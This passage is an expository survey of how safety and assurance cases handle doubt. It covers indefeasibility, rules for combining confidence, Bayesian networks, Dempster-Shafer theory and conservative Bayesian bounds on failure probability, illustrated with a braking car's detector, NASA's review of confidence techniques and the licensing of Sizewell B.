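The search for defeaters needs a stopping point. Bloomfield and Rushby use indefeasibility, which Rushby (2020) takes from the philosophy of knowledge in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*. He begins with an example from Bertrand Russell in which Alice looks at a clock that reads two and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time. If she learned that the clock had stopped, she would lose that reason.

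A carmaker is in Alice's position if it tested its detector only in dry weather and the detector happens to work in rain too. A belief is indefeasible if no new information would make its holder give it up. For practical use, Rushby requires only that the assessors cannot imagine any such information.

The search could take a lot of work, and reviewers could keep raising far-fetched objections indefinitely. Rushby expects a good assurance case to avoid this, because its developers will already have considered most objections and recorded the answers, so reviewers can dismiss new ones more quickly. This is plausible for a nuclear shutdown system with a few inputs, but a pedestrian detector can fail in far more ways, and its makers may have no recorded answer to many of them.

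### What software can check

A large safety case may contain hundreds of statements in ordinary English, and a tool that checks only the diagram cannot detect contradictions between them. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) automated part of this checking in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*. Safety-case writers label each statement with an object, a property and an environment. For ArduCopter, open-source software for flying drones, the statement "the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes three short entries. The tool then translates the labelled case into an answer-set program, a kind of logic program that can handle exceptions and missing information.

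A solver then tries to derive the top claim. If it cannot, the tool runs the negated claim and lists the unresolved defeaters. Authors can also write rules that define contradictions or required evidence. One rule forbids anything from being both safe and hazardous. Another requires every assessment in the case to be complete, and in the ArduCopter example the solver reported that the security assessment was incomplete.

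A solver can find omissions that a tired reviewer would miss. A language model can suggest some of the labels, but people still have to check them and supply the rules. If the trial environment is labelled "dry" and the conditions of use include "rain", a rule can flag the mismatch, but the solver cannot determine whether water from a sprinkler looks like rain in camera images.

### Inside the claim or outside it

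Probability can enter a safety case in two places. It is internal if it is part of the claim, as in "the detector is late or silent on at most 9 demands in 100,000". The argument then relies on a theory for calculating with that number. For the car, statistical testing uses a count of failure-free demands to derive a bound on the detector's failure probability, which is then added to the figure for the brakes.

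Probability is external to the argument if the claim contains no number and the assessor states how confident she is that the claim is true. For example, she might be 99% confident that the control program meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the internal form, in which the claim itself states a probability, whenever the safety case has to establish a number. They use external confidence mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would be worth gathering, although confidence that a program has no faults can also serve as the prior in a reliability calculation.

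A safety case can use both forms at once, as in "we are 95% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴".

For conventional software, the usual unconditional claim is correctness, which Rushby defines as meeting the functional requirements. Any departure from them is a fault, so confidence in correctness is confidence that there are no faults. The detector in the earlier example has no full specification, so its correctness cannot be defined this way. Its maker could define a correct output as the one a careful human labeller would give, but then the claim that the detector is correct is almost certainly false. It was wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images, so an assessor's confidence in its correctness should be zero. Even a perfect score on those images would not help much, because the claim also covers every image that nobody has labelled.

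Some narrower unconditional claims about the detector make sense. The maker can claim that the chip in the car produces the same outputs as the network in the laboratory, that no test image was also a training image, or that the detector always responds within 50 milliseconds. An assessor can state her confidence in each of these claims, but none of them implies that the detector will detect the child behind the van, and a claim about that must include a failure rate.

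Claims about the whole system are easier to define, since anyone can see whether the car stopped short of the pedestrian. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) assigns a probability to the claim that a system with ML components has a given system-level property, and applies this approach to an autonomous aviation system. This avoids having to define a correct detector. But "the car always stops in time" is about as unlikely to be true as "the detector is correct", so the claim about braking must still include a number.

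People who distrust external confidence figures have good reasons. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold. They also point out that words can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Their safeguard is to require assessors to resolve objections, such as the engineers' concerns about the seals, before calculating a probability.

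### Doubts that remain

Some doubts survive every investigation. An aircraft may be designed to tolerate one failed sensor, and two may fail. The authors can accept such a doubt as residual, but they have to show that its risk is below a threshold. The risk combines the likelihood that they are wrong to accept the doubt with the worst consequences if they are. Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes:

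| Class | Meaning | Example from the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold, so the authors must remove or reduce it | The car may drive in snow, and nobody tested the detector in snow |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Reviewers disagree about whether the detector was late in one trial |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is small enough to stay below the threshold together | There are ten such disagreements in 33,300 trials, and the authors have shown that ten are tolerable |
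| Negligible | Even a large number of similar doubts stays below the threshold | An automatic checker complains about the layout of the program text |

A finished case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable as a group. The logical assessment then ignores them.

This makes the threshold important, and Assurance 2.0 does not supply one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, notes that practitioners have to set their own. In its example, the safety case includes the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and a defeater against the evidence is unresolved. Whether that defeater counts as a residual doubt or means the safety case has failed depends on the threshold practitioners choose, which they have to justify.

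### Open environments

The most serious objection to indefeasibility is that nobody can think of everything, particularly on a public road. Goodenough and colleagues hold that no one will ever identify all the potential defeaters to a case, because the environment may change and people may use the system in unforeseen ways. Bloomfield and Rushby seem to concede the point in one of their formulations, from 2020, where they wrote that indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts that the assessors do not know about. Such doubts are always possible on a public road.

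Rushby replies that only an omniscient being could know that a system is safe, and that the best people can achieve is well-justified belief. He values the criterion because it is so demanding, requiring a safety case's authors to argue that they have thought of everything. His practical version asks only that assessors cannot imagine any damaging information. This is attainable, but it is easiest to meet when the assessors have little imagination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This should reveal more defeaters, though it cannot show that the team has found them all.

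There is a better answer for the braking car, because its claim allows some failures. The argument does not have to cover every situation if unforeseen ones can be shown to be rare. It could assume that the detector misses every pedestrian in an unforeseen situation, and reserve 1 of the 9 failures permitted per 100,000 demands for these cases. This would require evidence that such situations make up at most 1 in 100,000 demands. About 300,000 recorded encounters without a new kind of situation would support this at 95% confidence, provided that the reviewers can agree on what counts as new and that the streets do not change. If 100,000 cars with cameras each met a pedestrian once a week, they would record that many encounters in three weeks. To support a limit of one unforeseen situation in a billion demands, the same cars would need more than 570 years.

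## Calculating confidence through an argument

After a safety argument has passed the logical assessment, an assessor may still be more confident in some claims than in others. To calculate confidence in the top claim, she gives each claim at the bottom of the argument a probability of being true, then works upwards one step at a time.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the posterior probability as the measure of confidence in a claim that rests directly on evidence. At each higher step, the assessor multiplies her confidence in the subclaim by her confidence in the sideclaim, and by a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain. If these three values are 80%, 90% and 95%, her confidence in the claim above is 68.4%. The multiplication assumes that learning whether the sideclaim is true would not change her opinion of the subclaim.

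A step with several subclaims also needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the result enormously.

### Three subclaims and seven results

Suppose a step has three subclaims, and the assessor is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe seven ways to combine such figures:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | The claim needs all three subclaims; this is a lower limit, however they are related |
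| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The claim needs all three, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The claim needs all three, and each later figure takes the earlier subclaims as true |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each subclaim covers a separate, equal part of the claim |
| Weighted partition | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | Each subclaim covers a separate part of known weight |
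| Containment | the largest of the three | 0.90 | Each subclaim supports the whole claim, and the weaker ones add nothing |
| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Each subclaim supports the whole claim, and the doubts are independent |

Suppose the argument that the braking car is safe enough depends on three subclaims: its camera stays clean, its detector meets its target, and its brakes meet theirs. The assessor's doubts about these subclaims are 10%, 15% and 20%. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, 45%, so she can be at least 55% confident that all three are true. Her confidence should be exactly 55% if no two of the subclaims can be false together. She cannot be more confident in all three than in the least certain one, so her confidence in all three should lie between 55% and 80%.

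To narrow that range, she has to know how the subclaims depend on one another. If they are independent, she multiplies her confidence in each and gets 61.2%. If they are related, she can use the conditional chain, multiplying her confidence in the camera by her confidence in the detector given a clean camera, and then by her confidence in the brakes given both. With conditional figures of 89% and 95%, the result is 76.1%. The chain is always correct, but she has to estimate the conditional figures.

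Some claims have several lines of support, any of which might be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run, such as leftovers from debugging. Both testing and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, support this claim. Bloomfield and Rushby draw all the ways the claim could be false as an area, and each subclaim as a patch covering the ways it rules out. Confidence in the claim is the total area covered.

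If the smaller patches lie entirely inside the largest one, they add nothing, and confidence by containment is 90%. Nobody would deliberately collect such redundant evidence, but 90% is a safe minimum when the assessor does not know how the patches overlap. A way for the claim to be false goes undetected only if it escapes all three methods. If the methods miss things independently, the assessor can multiply their doubts, which gives 99.7% confidence. The independence assumption matters most when confidence is low. Two subclaims at 49% give 74% by the product of doubts, but without independence the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

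For a partition, the assessor divides the area into separate regions, such as different hazards or operating conditions, and weights her confidence in each region by its share of the concern. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three confidence figures average 86.5%.

The same three figures can therefore leave a doubt of 0.3% or 45%, a 150-fold difference. Whether the assessor assigns 85% or 90% to one of the subclaims matters little by comparison.

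### When diverse evidence counts too much or too little

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor is 95% confident in the claim about unreachable code from testing and 90% confident from static analysis. Multiplying the 5% and 10% doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. But she is only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 0.9 and get about 89.6%. This is lower than the 95% she had from testing alone, so adding a second method appears to have made her less confident. The drop occurs because the multiplication gives the argument no credit if the methods are too similar, even though the test results would still stand. If she keeps the 95% for that case, her overall confidence is about 99%.

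The product of doubts can also give far too much confidence. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident before she saw any results, because the developer had a good reputation. Testing raised this to 95%. The static analysis was uninformative, so on that evidence alone she would still be 90% confident. Bayes' theorem gives 95% for the two together, but the product of doubts gives 99.5%, because it counts the developer's reputation twice. The rule is safe only if each figure reflects just what that piece of evidence contributed, and a posterior probability also includes the prior.

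### Why the authors withdrew their earlier rules

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product for every step, or the sum of doubts where subclaims might be correlated. They no longer recommend either for general use, because confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument's content. If an argument has 100 claims at the bottom, each 99% certain, the product gives 37% confidence in the top claim and the sum of doubts gives zero, however the author arranges the claims. Both rules also reduce confidence when an author adds a second, diverse source of evidence, even though this should increase it.

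That is a good reason not to use the rules for diverse evidence. But when a claim needs all its subclaims, a low result may be correct, because many small doubts can add up to a large one. Bloomfield and Rushby still accept the product in some cases and suggest using both older rules as supplementary checks, because these rules are sensitive to weak subclaims.

### Ten hazards at 95%

Safety arguments often divide the top claim by hazard. Suppose a system has ten hazards and the assessor is 95% confident that each is under control. Averaging these confidences gives 95% confidence in the top claim, multiplying them gives about 60%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 50%.

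If the system is safe only when all ten hazards are under control, the product of the ten confidences is the right figure for independent doubts. Confidence is at least 50% whether or not the doubts are independent. The average is the highest possible figure, and would be right if the ten doubts were really a single doubt, such as one about a simulator the engineers used for every hazard.

Otherwise, the average is the probability that a hazard picked at random is under control, not the probability that the system is safe. If nine hazards are certainly under control and the tenth certainly is not, the average is 90% even though the system is certainly unsafe.

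Bloomfield and Rushby derive the partition rule correctly, but each percentage in it is, unusually, relative to the hazard's share of the total concern. With ten equal shares, each hazard begins with a tenth of the doubt, and an argument that removes 95% of that tenth leaves a doubt of 0.5%. The assessor is then 99.5% confident that each hazard is under control, and the ten doubts add up to 5%. Averaging the relative percentages and summing the doubts therefore both give an overall confidence of 95%. But an assessor who is asked about a hazard will naturally give the ordinary probability that it is under control, and averaging those probabilities overstates the safety of the system.

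Bloomfield and Rushby themselves average the confidence in each subclaim in an argument that a program is correct. The subclaims are that the specification is correct (99%), that the program passed its tests (97%) and that the test oracle, which judges the results, is correct (92%). The average is 96%, but the argument needs all three to be true, and confidence in that can't exceed 92%. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out dependencies between the subclaims, and they reanalyse the example with a Bayesian network.

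### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity directly affects another. Every node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the quantities that affect it. Software uses Bayes' theorem to work out how learning the value of one node changes the probabilities of the rest.

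In the testing example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The program has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The oracle also comes from the specification, so one mistake there can cause a fault in the program and make the oracle miss it. Similarly, if the people who label a pedestrian detector's training and test images follow the same faulty instructions, the detector would learn the mistake and then pass a test whose labels contain it.

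Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program passes the tests 33.07% of the time. Passing raises the probability that a program is correct only from about 98.5% to 99.49%. A program that fails is still 59% likely to be correct, mostly because the oracle is unreliable.

They then add a check on how testable the specification is, meaning how likely tests based on it are to reveal its mistakes. A correct specification gets a high score 95% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. A high score also makes a correct oracle more likely. If engineers test only programs whose specifications score highly, the chance of accepting an incorrect program falls from 33.07% to 13.33%. The chance that a program which fails its tests is correct falls from 59% to 36%.

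The two published acceptance figures do not follow from the probabilities in the paper. Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that a bad oracle passes an incorrect program at 30%, which would make the figures 13.7% and 7.6%. The published figures require a chance of about 86%. The specification check reduces wrong acceptances by a factor of 1.8 at 30%, compared with 2.5 at the higher chance.

The inputs were "plucked from the air", and Bloomfield and Rushby care more about the relationships between them. An assessor who varies the figures will find that the oracle matters a great deal, although the original argument assumed it was correct. Software cannot derive such a network from the safety case, because the diagram of an argument does not show how its subclaims depend on one another. A person has to work that out, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for steps with complicated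 dependencies.

### Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

Ordinary probability divides all belief between a claim and its negation. An assessor with no evidence about a detector and one with a lot of evenly balanced evidence may both say 50%. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor leave some of her belief uncommitted.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, work through an example in which two pieces of evidence support a claim that a hazard is rare enough:

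| | Supports the claim | Counts against it | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Testing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A fault tree analysis traces how combinations of smaller failures could cause a hazard. Dempster's rule multiplies every entry for the analysis by every entry for the testing. The products in which both entries support the claim, or one supports it and the other is uncommitted, add up to 0.35 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.66. Those in which one entry is for the claim and the other against add up to 0.19. The rule discards these and divides the remaining products by their total, 0.81. Support for the claim, called belief, is therefore 0.66 / 0.81 = 0.815. Another 0.111 counts against the claim, and 0.074 remains uncommitted. The claim's plausibility is everything that does not count against it, or 0.815 + 0.074 = 0.889.

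Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also divides an opinion into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to one. It treats them as a summary of past observations, with b/u measuring the favourable evidence and d/u the unfavourable. The fault tree analysis is then worth 3.5 units for the claim and 0.5 against, and the testing 1.67 for and 0.67 against. Jøsang's consensus rule adds these amounts and converts the totals back into an opinion:

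b = (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.705

In subjective logic, the two pieces of evidence give a belief of 0.705, a disbelief of 0.159 and an uncertainty of 0.136. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the same evidence gives a belief of 0.815. Subjective logic's consensus rule pools the observations, so the ratio of belief to disbelief, here 4.4, always lies between those of the two sources, which are 7 for the analysis and 2.5 for the testing. Dempster's rule gives extra weight to agreement between sources and produces a ratio of 7.3, higher than either. An assessor needs a reason to prefer one rule before she can attach much meaning to the result.

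Bloomfield and Rushby reject both approaches for the interior of an argument because the calculations mix logical and numerical assessment. Resolving conflicting evidence first avoids hiding a contradiction in a division by 0.81, but it also loses the separate figure for uncertainty, which could be useful when evidence about a new ML component is limited.

Other methods avoid precise probabilities. Certus, a notation that Diemert and Weber proposed in 2025, uses fuzzy sets, in which a confidence figure can belong partly to "high" and partly to "very high". The logical assessment in Assurance 2.0 marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. These three values prevent false precision, but they cannot show that one accepted claim is weaker than another.

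### Counterexamples from NASA

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 techniques for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed some inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had an example they could not sensibly vary. Bloomfield and Rushby published their new rules after this review, but they respond to its main objections because some of their arithmetic is similar to that of the reviewed techniques.

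Several techniques allow strong evidence about some hazards to hide weak evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway applied one of them, a Dempster-Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues, to a system with 21 hazards. When they supposed that engineers had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, making the proof for one hazard worthless, support for the overall safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. Support was still 0.777 when they instead supposed that operating records showed one hazard occurring far too often.

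Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach the calculation in such cases. An assessor would not accept a claim with so little support, and the operating record would be a defeater that somebody had to resolve. This reply works for a worthless proof or a failed test, but less well for a moderate weakness. Suppose an assessor accepts 20 claims at 99% confidence and one at 70%. The average is 97.6%, which hides the weak claim, while the product is 57%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the logical assessment cannot express such differences and expect the numerical one to reveal them. If the numerical assessment uses the average, it reveals them only when somebody examines the individual figures.

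The result can also depend on how engineers divide the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the 21 hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence, and report that support dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure appears to be an arithmetic error that results from dividing the scores of the three remaining hazards by 21. The technique's formula divides them by three, which gives 0.555. Their objection still holds, because relabelling hazards should not reduce support to 0.555 either. They also say the technique would reject the argument, but this is no longer clear, because 0.555 is still far above the uncommitted share.

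Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because a partition should follow natural divisions and because a test campaign split into ten parts would provide less confidence in each part. This reply is reasonable for test campaigns but fails for hazards, because anyone who is 95% confident that the car detects pedestrians well enough both by day and by night must be at least 95% confident about each separately. Their weights are a better answer. If the stronger subclaim carries half the weight, its ten parts should carry 5% each, and the result remains 72.5%. The average rises because the published examples use equal weights, although someone still has to justify any other weights.

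Cyra and Górski's technique has the opposite problem because, when a claim needs every subclaim, it in effect multiplies the confidence in each. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 20 hazards, with very high confidence or certainty that 17 were under control and high confidence that the other three were. The result was very low confidence in the system's safety, similar to the result for a system with almost no evidence that one hazard was under control. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this criticism and cite such behaviour as a reason for abandoning the product as a general rule. They may be conceding too much. Low confidence is not absurd here, because twenty independent claims at 95% have only a 36% chance of all being true. The stronger objection is that one figure cannot distinguish many small doubts from a single serious one, even though they call for different action.

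Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest success is with a network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng for the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated its known hazards. The assessor is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the network gives 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway changed the 85% to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose only to 90.0%. When they changed it to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, even though the assessor now had almost no confidence in the list. If completeness is instead treated as a sideclaim, multiplication gives 76.5% for the original example, 89.9% for the higher value and 0.09% for the lower one. The 0.09% is best read as a minimum, because a system with an incomplete hazard list might still be safe, although the argument would give no reason to believe it.

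Other counterexamples involve badly chosen inputs. One network records how often failures occur separately from how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway described one system whose common failures are trivial and another whose common failures are disastrous. The second has about a million times the expected harm, but the network gives the same result for both. A list of hazards can also score very highly on a questionnaire by Nair and colleagues when one incompetent engineer compiled it and another checked it, provided that they worked independently, attended the training and had their lack of competence documented. A reviewer therefore still has to judge whether the engineers were competent. Bloomfield and Rushby do not answer these two examples individually, but they do insist that a network has to reflect the particular case.

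Graydon and Holloway also doubted that the techniques were practical. Few of the papers explained how much confidence would justify putting a system into service, and none had a trustworthy source for the required probabilities. The network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng needs twelve nodes and nine input probabilities for every step. Nair and colleagues' method needs at least 51 diagram elements for every piece of evidence, and a large safety case may cite thousands of pieces.

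### Trying the methods out

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the earlier product and sum-of-doubts rules to part of its safety case about cyber attacks. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, one claim was that a dangerous function would be out of service within a week. It had three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every novel cyber attack within a day (48%).
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection (81%).
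- The developer takes the system offline within a day of the top claim becoming false (56%).

The product is about 22%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider 22% exact for these inputs, because the confidence in each later subclaim assumes the earlier ones are true, so the product is a chain of conditional probabilities. An average would have given 62%, even though every stage in the sequence has to work. The assessors hardly needed the calculation to find the problem, since they thought the monitoring claim was more likely false than true. Under the current version of Assurance 2.0, the argument should have stopped there until somebody improved the monitoring or changed the claim.

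*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found that, for a safety case fragment with just seven components, 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. That level would be hard to justify for predictions about future attacks, and a complete case would need even higher figures. The study notes that diverse lines of argument might help, and it found that trying to assign numbers helped improve the safety case.

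It also proposed a way to make the inputs more reproducible. The study used language models in place of experts in a Delphi exercise, in which participants make separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Other people can repeat the exercise cheaply with models, but models with similar training may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a figure is right.

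Practitioners have shown little enthusiasm for calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that participants in a 2024 study by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 19 people who work on assurance cases, doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and that quantitative methods gave trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations, used alongside review and logical assessment, will ease these doubts, but have not yet shown that practitioners are persuaded.

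Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments among the 12 techniques. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge small arguments on a verbal scale of confidence and acceptability. The students' answers typically differed from the technique's by 0.66 to 1.10 categories, about as much as a student's answers differed when the student judged the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the same answers to tune the technique, and the students and the technique could agree and both be wrong. Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation of their method. Thirteen agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral, but none of them had data on whether it did.

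Neither assessment compared calculated confidence with what later happened to real systems, so as of 2016 none of the 12 techniques had passed such a test. Bloomfield and Rushby support their newer rules with derivations and invented examples, which show that the arithmetic follows from the assumptions but not that assessors choose the right assumptions or supply accurate figures.

Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors reach similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems given higher confidence have fewer accidents. The comparison with accidents would be slow, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Researchers could start with individual claims that can soon be checked, such as a prediction that a detector will pass its next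 trial. Even then, an assessor who reports 99% confidence would need to make about 300 independent predictions without a mistake to support that figure, by the same calculation used for failure-free tests.

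## From doubt about the argument to a bound on failure probability

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a safety argument that concludes a system fails on at most one demand in ten million. A regulator deciding whether to approve the system wants to know how likely it is to fail on the next demand. That probability depends mostly on how often the system might fail if the argument is wrong.

### Adding the doubt to the risk

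The law of total probability combines the two numbers. If R is the probability of failure on the next demand, and "ok" means that the argument is right, then

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies this to airliners. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it accepts a risk of up to

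0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If engineers improved the claim from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the total would still be about 10⁻³. The gap remains large even with much higher confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*) assume 99% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and a failure probability of 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong, and get 10⁻⁵.

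The figures are illustrative, but Bishop and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where approved safety claims proved badly wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) similarly argues that, for low-probability, high-stakes risks in general, a flaw in the argument can matter more than the probability it produces.

R combines chance in the world with doubt about the argument. That is reasonable for one passenger on one flight, but it doesn't show how likely a fleet is to have many accidents. If an airliner certainly had an accident probability of 10⁻³ per flight, there would be a 63% chance of at least one accident in 1,000 flights. In Strigini's example the chance is only about 10%, but a model from the bad group would have about ten accidents in those flights unless it was grounded. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases. Close monitoring prevents far more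 accidents in the second case, because the first accident or near miss is strong evidence that the whole model is bad.

Regulators already take such precautions by monitoring new systems in service, and companies often introduce them in small numbers. But the official risk figure is normally calculated as if the approved claim were true. Bishop and colleagues suggest several reasons, including simplicity and commercial and political pressure. They also think that many people who accept that "safe" means "accidents are improbable" are uneasy when the probability itself is uncertain.

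### One cautious number before operation

The method for turning such doubt into a usable bound grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) report that the plant's computer-based protection system originally had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim than before.

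At one stage, people seemed to be reasoning that they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so they could claim 10⁻³ and treat that figure as true. The 2011 paper examines whether anyone can justify this. Let y be the bound in the stronger claim and x the assessor's doubt about it. She says nothing else about the pfd. In the worst case consistent with her statement, the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

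(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The bound on failure probability can never be smaller than the assessor's doubt about the argument. To use 10⁻³ as a safe figure based on a belief in 10⁻⁴, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. An assessor who is 99% confident in 10⁻⁵ can claim only about 10⁻², so the informal reasoning is too optimistic even when it retreats a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³.

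After Sizewell B, members of a British study group suggested that plant owners should have to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety figures. Nobody had adopted this as a formal requirement by 2011. IEC 61508 also did not specify how confident anyone must be that a system belongs in its SIL band.

### What failure-free operation adds

The bound becomes much more useful once the system has worked for a while, because a system that always fails could not have handled a single demand. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) takes this record of successful operation into account. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, considers every prior consistent with them, updates each on the operating record, and keeps the most pessimistic result.

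With one belief (confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y), the calculation goes like this:

1. Place the probability 1 − x at y, the worst pfd that the claim allows.
2. Place the doubt x at a single higher value, z.
3. Update on n demands without a failure. The expected pfd, which is also the probability of failure on the next demand, is now

   [(1 − x)y(1 − y)ⁿ + xz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

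4. Choose the z that makes this as large as possible.

If z is close to one, the system would almost certainly have failed already, so little doubt remains. If z is only slightly above y, the system could easily have passed but is hardly worse than claimed. The most damaging value is in between, roughly 1/n above y, so the worst flaw that could plausibly have gone undetected gets smaller as the record grows.

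A prior that spreads the probability out cannot give a worse answer. To prove this, Bishop and colleagues replace the spread on each side of y with a single point that has the same average chance of surviving n + 1 demands. By Jensen's inequality, the replacement cannot reduce the chance of surviving the first n. A system that has survived those n demands is therefore at least as likely as before to fail on demand n + 1.

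When n is large and y is small, the bound is close to y + c/n, where c depends only on the starting doubt. For a claim that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵:

| Starting doubt | c | Bound before operation | After 1,000 failure-free demands | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.085 | 0.2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 0.039 | 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 0.019 | 0.05 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
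| 1% | 0.0037 | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first few successful demands lower the bound the most. The assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is no worse than 10⁻⁵ can claim a bound of 10⁻³ after only four successes. These results depend on the usual conditions for statistical testing.

The bound never falls below y, however long the system runs. Bishop and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, since most people would regard a very long record without failure as evidence of a very low pfd. The bound stops at y because the first step of the calculation places all of the trusted probability there.

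### Software that may have no faults

The assessor could remove this limit by stating her confidence in a lower bound, such as 10⁻⁸, but people are poor at judging the extremes of a probability distribution. Bishop and colleagues think that an expert would be more comfortable judging the chance that the software has no faults. She might reason that its function and design are simple and it has passed some formal verification, so its developers may have got it completely right. Such evidence hardly helps her judge whether faulty software has a pfd of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸.

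Believing that the software has no faults makes a large difference after testing. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ and then sees 1,000 demands without a failure. If she says nothing about freedom from faults, the bound on the expected pfd is 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. If she is also 50% confident that the software has no faults, the bound is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. If she is 90% confident that it has none, the bound is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵.

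The last figure is an example of a simple rule. An assessor who is 90% confident that the software never fails has a remaining 10% to place at the most damaging pfd, which turns out to be about 1.04/n. Software with that pfd has a 35% chance of handling n demands without a failure. The expected pfd is therefore at most

(0.1 × 0.35 × 1.04/n) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35) ≈ 0.039/n

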